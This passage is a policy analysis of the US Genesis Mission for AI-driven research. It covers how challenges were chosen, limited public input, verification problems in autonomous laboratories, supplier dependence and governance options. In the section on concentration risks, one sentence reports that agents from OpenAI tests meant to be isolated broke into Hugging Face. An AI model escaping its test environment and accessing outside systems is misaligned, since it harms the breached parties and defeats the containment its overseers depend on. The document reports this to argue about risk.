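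The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) promised a framework for using AI scientists safely in British research, to be developed with the teams that build these systems and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. The passage on the framework gives the public no role. A public dialogue on AI scientists would have a much clearer purpose if it fed into that framework, because the government would then have to decide what to do with the answers.

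## The Genesis Mission: central direction and the case for it

The UK government plans to develop its rules for AI scientists with the teams that build them. The US government is building research agents itself through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Officials choose the problems, run the computing platform and decide who may use it. The Department of Energy, which leads the programme, wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

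### Who runs it

According to the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Secretary of Energy sets priorities and carries out the programme, while the President's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's Under Secretary for Science, is the programme's director.

The order calls for an American Science and Security Platform that combines supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models for particular sciences, robotic laboratories, and agents that evaluate experiments and automate research. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes two groups that share most of this work. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops models and agents. The American Science Cloud supplies data, computing, software that coordinates agents, secure areas, and access controls.

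Companies provide much of the technology. The think tank IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* counts at least 24 organisations with signed agreements, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Members of a separate Genesis Mission Consortium contribute computing, model access or expertise in return for access to the department's data and facilities. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that this consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November. By then industry had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion.

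### How officials chose the challenges

The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges in areas such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The science adviser then had 30 days to expand the list with other agencies. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that a department committee was drafting the list in December. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, 80 days after the order. They include delivering fusion energy, planning the power grid, running autonomous laboratories and digitising 80 years of nuclear research.

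IFP found that most of the challenges came from projects already under way at the department's 17 national laboratories. This saved time and gave scientists at those laboratories an indirect influence on the agenda that scientists elsewhere lacked.

According to Gil, a problem suits the programme if it has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at it as the model grows and trains on more data (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). This is a sensible way to predict where AI will work, but it doesn't help decide which problems matter most. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* also assumes that AI is the remedy. Its entry on buildings, for example, describes slow permits and faulty controls, then moves straight to an "AI Solution".

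The Secretary must review the list every year with the science adviser and other agencies, in light of progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. The order gives outside researchers and the public no role in that review.

### What it had delivered by late 2026

In spring 2026 the department offered $293 million for research teams in 21 areas, of which 17 were challenges from the list and four were needs of the platform. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported that the department received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times its previous record.

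The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July, according to its announcement *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. By October the total had reached 297, about 6% of the proposals. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million. One will fund a shared system to design and run particle accelerators autonomously, and another will fund the use of several agents to manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

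The department had also unveiled the platform and promised the funded teams access. It is too early to judge the scientific results. The smaller projects last nine months, with a decision on further funding after six, so those chosen in July could not have finished by December. The order required a first annual report to the President by 24 November 2026, including on measurable scientific advances, but did not require anyone to publish it.

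### Where outsiders could give input

| Opportunity | Who could take part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on AI for national security, late 2025 | Companies and other outside organisations | A separate funding route for the security challenges, though the link is unclear |
| Call for proposals | Teams from laboratories, universities, companies and non-profits | 297 projects on topics that the department had set |
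| Consortium working groups | Member organisations | Joint work on data standards, model validation, computing and robotics |
| Summit for universities and science philanthropies | Invited institutions | A summary of themes to guide the department's planning |
| Advisory committee | 21 experts, plus members of the public in a comment session | Advice on future priorities, after the first challenges were public |
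| Congress | Elected representatives | Refusal of the White House's main budget request |

The advisory committee, which seems the natural place for scientists to influence the agenda, came into the process late. Until 2025, six committees advised the department on separate fields, the oldest since 1967. McKenzie (2025) reports in *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees* that the department replaced them with one committee whose members Gil appoints. Gil argued that a single committee would handle interdisciplinary research more flexibly.

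On 26 March 2026, six weeks after the department published its challenges, Gil (2026) asked the Office of Science Advisory Committee for a ten-year roadmap based on "inclusive and broad stakeholder input". A subcommittee presented its work on 17 July. The committee's *Agenda* (2026) lists two presenters, one from the University of Arizona and one from Google DeepMind. It also lists half an hour for public comment under a "10-minute rule", which left time for three speakers if each used the full ten minutes.

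The department announced the first 278 projects five days later. Applicants had submitted their proposals by May, so the subcommittee's advice came too late to change the topics. It could still affect later lists of challenges, because Gil asked what would keep the set "world-leading". In its slides, the subcommittee favours fusion, energy systems, materials, precision health and national security, which is close to what the department had already chosen.

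Scientists had more influence through the call for proposals. Officials set the research areas, but each team chose its own question and methods, much as Fujimura's agent did within a given field. Reviewers then selected projects on merit. Only the teams that won funding gained control this way. Thousands of other teams were rejected, and people without a research team could not apply.

Congress was the public's strongest representative. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology that would support the Genesis Mission, and Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee recommended up to about $467.8 million for work related to the programme. Congress can therefore limit how much research the programme does, much as the computing pool does in Research City, but so far it has left the choice of problems to officials.

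### Scale, speed and responsibility

Supporters of central development first point to scale. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory trained a model for nuclear and particle physics on 300 petabytes of data from one particle collider. A volunteer network could not build the collider or store that much data. Gil says even the national laboratories have far less computing than their scientists could use. A national programme can also connect the collider, the computers and the robotic laboratories, which would otherwise belong to separate institutions.

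Their second argument is speed. "We just have to act like our lives depend on it," Gil told a House committee in December 2025. He said that AI already made some work 100 to 10,000 times faster, and that an adversary who adopted it first would be 1,000 times better, rather than 10% better.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because making one step faster does not speed up the others. If AI accelerates a share *p* of a project's working time by a factor *s*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

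1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If simulations take half of a project's time and AI makes them 1,000 times faster, the whole project becomes about twice as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.0005)). Even if simulations take 90% of the time, the gain is less than tenfold. A twofold gain would still be impressive, and it would match the programme's official goal.

Urgency is also a weak reason to skip consultation. The first awards for work on the challenges came 240 days after the order, so a four-week public consultation on the list would have added at most 12% to that time. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI received more than 600 replies in about a week.

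A stronger argument for central direction is that it makes clear who is responsible. If an agent in an open network causes harm, investigators may have to work out whether the model's developer, the volunteer or the organiser is to blame. In the Genesis Mission, the Secretary and a named director answer for the programme, and Congress can question them in public and cut their budget.

But holding them to account is harder without clear goals. Gil told the House committee that success would show in computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists used them. Most of these measure resources and activity, not discoveries. Some challenges do have numerical targets, such as halving the operating costs of nuclear power or making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. IFP recommends choosing a few outcomes of this kind. It points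 out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had one goal rather than 26.

### Sensitive data and dangerous uses

The department holds records about nuclear materials that it could not share with an open network. The order requires strict vetting of users and protects classified, private and commercially valuable data. The need to protect such data is a convincing argument for central direction of security work, but a less convincing one for challenges such as predicting water supplies, where wider access could help others find errors.

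The strongest argument for central control is the risk of misuse. Once an agent and its underlying model are public, nobody can refuse a user or withdraw the copies. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) is a roadmap by 28 researchers for a grassroots network of autonomous laboratories. It warns that capable models and remotely accessible laboratories make it easier for non-experts to run sophisticated experiments, and that current biosecurity policy does not address this risk.

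In a cloud laboratory, robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers specify as computer code. Someone could design an experiment in one country and have it performed in another, and screening of these requests remains largely voluntary. A central facility can check who its users are, review requests before running them, and stop the work. That could prevent some biological or chemical misuse that an agent's own safeguards had missed.

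But central control covers only the programme's own facilities. Two startups are also building laboratories for automated discovery: Lila Sciences, which has raised about $500 million, and Periodic Labs, which has raised about $300 million. Someone the department turned away could try a private laboratory with weaker checks. Rules that applied to every laboratory would close that gap, and LawAI sees the order as an opportunity to modernise federal oversight of research that could be used for harm.

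Concentration also creates risks, because a platform that holds valuable data and controls laboratory equipment is an attractive target for thieves and hostile governments. Central ownership does not guarantee that agents stay under control either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI tests that were supposed to be isolated.

### Why verification may be the harder part

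In the roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give the research community's own account of what slows automated science: "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is."

Their main example is an autonomous laboratory that reported making dozens of new materials. Later analysis showed that many were versions of known materials, that software had interpreted the measurements less well than an expert would, and that one compound had leaked from the training data. The laboratory's researchers published a correction, which described the compounds as new to a prediction platform, not to science. The robots had worked properly, but the mistake was to accept the automated analysis without an independent check.

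*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, also concludes that capability is abundant but independent verification is scarce. It describes laboratory experiments as a form of built-in verification, because they test claims against the physical world. The materials case shows the limits of that idea, since the samples were real but someone still had to identify them correctly.

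Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give several reasons why checking is hard. Language models may behave differently each time, which makes results difficult to reproduce, and their fluent writing hides errors. A result may look new only because the reviewer does not know what was in the training data. Long projects with many agents and laboratories create more chances for mistakes. Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check a formal proof, but only measurement can establish that a material has the properties an agent predicted.

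Some of the roadmap's evidence is already dated. For example, it cites AstaBench to show that agents finish only a small fraction of complete research tasks, but newer systems do far better. That progress strengthens its central claim, because better agents produce candidates faster. If agents propose 100 materials a month and specialists can test ten, doubling the computing increases the number of untested materials from 90 a month to 190 and doesn't increase the number confirmed.

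The roadmap's scorecard supports the same conclusion. Of the 14 milestones the network set a year earlier, it lists none as achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as redefined. Work that depended mainly on better models advanced fastest, while work that needed institutions to cooperate lagged. The four new milestones concern verification throughout an experiment, a benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency, screening where digital designs become physical experiments, and reliable identities for agents that work across institutions.

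For individual projects, the researchers recommend keeping complete records, including model versions, tool calls and human approvals. They also recommend checking important actions against measurements the agent does not control, and letting agents do more alone only as evidence of their reliability grows. The Department of Energy sponsored the research behind the roadmap, which one of the department's laboratories published. The researchers therefore had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of automated science, though they may be too favorable to the Genesis Mission.

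Secrecy makes verification harder. Outside scientists could question the laboratory's claims about the new materials because it had published them, but they may never see the results of classified projects. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a separate part of the department, handles the security challenges. Company partners may also have commercial reasons to withhold data. Internal reviewers can still find mistakes, but they work for the organisation that wants the project to succeed.

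### Dependence on suppliers

The Genesis Mission has many company partners, so no single company appears to control its models. But a scientist who relies on the platform for computing, data, models and laboratory time could lose all four if the department refused access or Congress cut the budget. If the scientist got them from four separate suppliers, losing one supplier would leave the other three in place, although combining the tools would take more work.

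Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that most deployed agents, in science and elsewhere, rely on a few proprietary models. A company can stop offering such a model in some countries, or change it in the middle of a study, which makes the study harder to repeat. The researchers want laboratories to treat models like instruments, recording their versions and planning their retirement. They also favour models with clear records of their training data and open weights, which users can download and keep. Open weights would reduce dependence on suppliers but make dangerous uses harder to control.

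### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

A programme that has 26 challenges and favours problems where more data improves results could draw researchers away from other subjects. IFP warns that AI will not accelerate every field equally and that some fields lack the necessary data or instruments. It asks the department to keep funding ideas that scientists propose themselves, and credits small, early grants with contributing to the gene-editing tool CRISPR and to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

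Funding could narrow research even if nobody intends it, because most of the programme's money comes from the department's regular budget. Gil disputes reports that the department is diverting research money to the Genesis Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

However, AI may narrow research without any central direction. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a large-scale analysis which found that researchers who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that the range of topics scientists collectively study shrinks. The higher publication and citation counts don't prove that AI made anyone more productive, since ambitious researchers may have adopted it sooner.

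Experiments with agents suggest one way this could happen. As Asaria and colleagues note, language models keep generating the same ideas, and most of Fujimura's unsupervised runs relied on the same kind of data. The models, their instructions and the available data were enough to produce this repetition without a government choosing the topics.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of central direction on the range of topics studied. To isolate it, researchers would have to compare AI users inside the Genesis Mission with similar AI users who choose their own topics, before and after the programme began. If the range shrank equally in both groups, AI use would be the more likely cause. If it shrank more inside the programme, that would suggest central direction narrows the range further.

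Counting the topics would not be enough, because a few of them could take most of the money. A better measure is the effective number of topics,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each *p* is one topic's share of the projects or the money. Ten equal topics give an effective number of ten. If one topic takes half of the money and the other nine divide the rest equally, all ten survive, but the effective number falls to 3.6.

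The department has so far spread its smaller grants, of $500,000 to $750,000 each, over many teams, which should encourage variety. But a single nuclear energy project received $60 million, about a fifth of what the department first offered for the entire call. If the department published its spending on each challenge, anyone could calculate the effective number and track it from year to year.

A central funder could also widen research, for example by paying for data in neglected fields. Individual scientists have little reason to collect such data, because the work may take years and bring few citations. Gil has promised to prepare datasets field by field. The effect on variety depends on whether the department includes fields outside its 26 challenges.

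### Central facilities with shared decisions

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider central and open development complementary, because large programmes supply computing, models and money, while grassroots networks supply common standards and include institutions with few resources. They point to a National Science Foundation programme that plans a network of remotely operated laboratories with shared standards for data and AI.

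The department could keep the facilities secure but let scientists choose some of the problems, for example by reserving a tenth of the platform's computing for questions outside its list. Under one of the committees it abolished, a panel of particle physicists drew up ten-year priorities for the whole field. New panels could rank problems in the same way while the department continued to vet users and protect data. The department would have to follow their choices within the reserved share, or this would be just another consultation. Reserving the share would also make the programme less focused, contrary to IFP's recommendation.

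The department could also open its annual review of the challenges. The Aspen Institute drafted its policy recommendations on AI in science from expert discussions, then asked reviewers who had not taken part whether the proposals were realistic and gave responsibility to the right people. A similar review of the challenge list could include patients or people who live near nuclear sites, and the department could publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

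Outside evaluators would help most with verification. Suppose the programme announced 200 new materials and an independent laboratory remade 30 chosen at random. If all 30 had the claimed properties, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the announced materials were wrong. They would need samples and experimental records, but not access to the whole platform. For classified work, evaluators with security clearance could publish the success rate without revealing the details. The evaluators should not depend on the department for their jobs, and someone other than the programme's director should appoint them.

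A third arrangement would let anyone use an agent to read papers, write code or propose an experiment, but would require laboratories to check the customer and the request before doing anything dangerous. Some policy researchers have proposed such checks for cloud laboratories, along with a security consortium modelled on self-regulation by companies that make DNA to order. Controlling laboratories would preserve more freedom than restricting agents, though it would not stop someone with a private laboratory.

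Congress could require any of these arrangements as a condition of funding. The department's temporary funding expires on 11 December 2026, and lawmakers have not yet agreed how much the Genesis Mission will receive for the following year.
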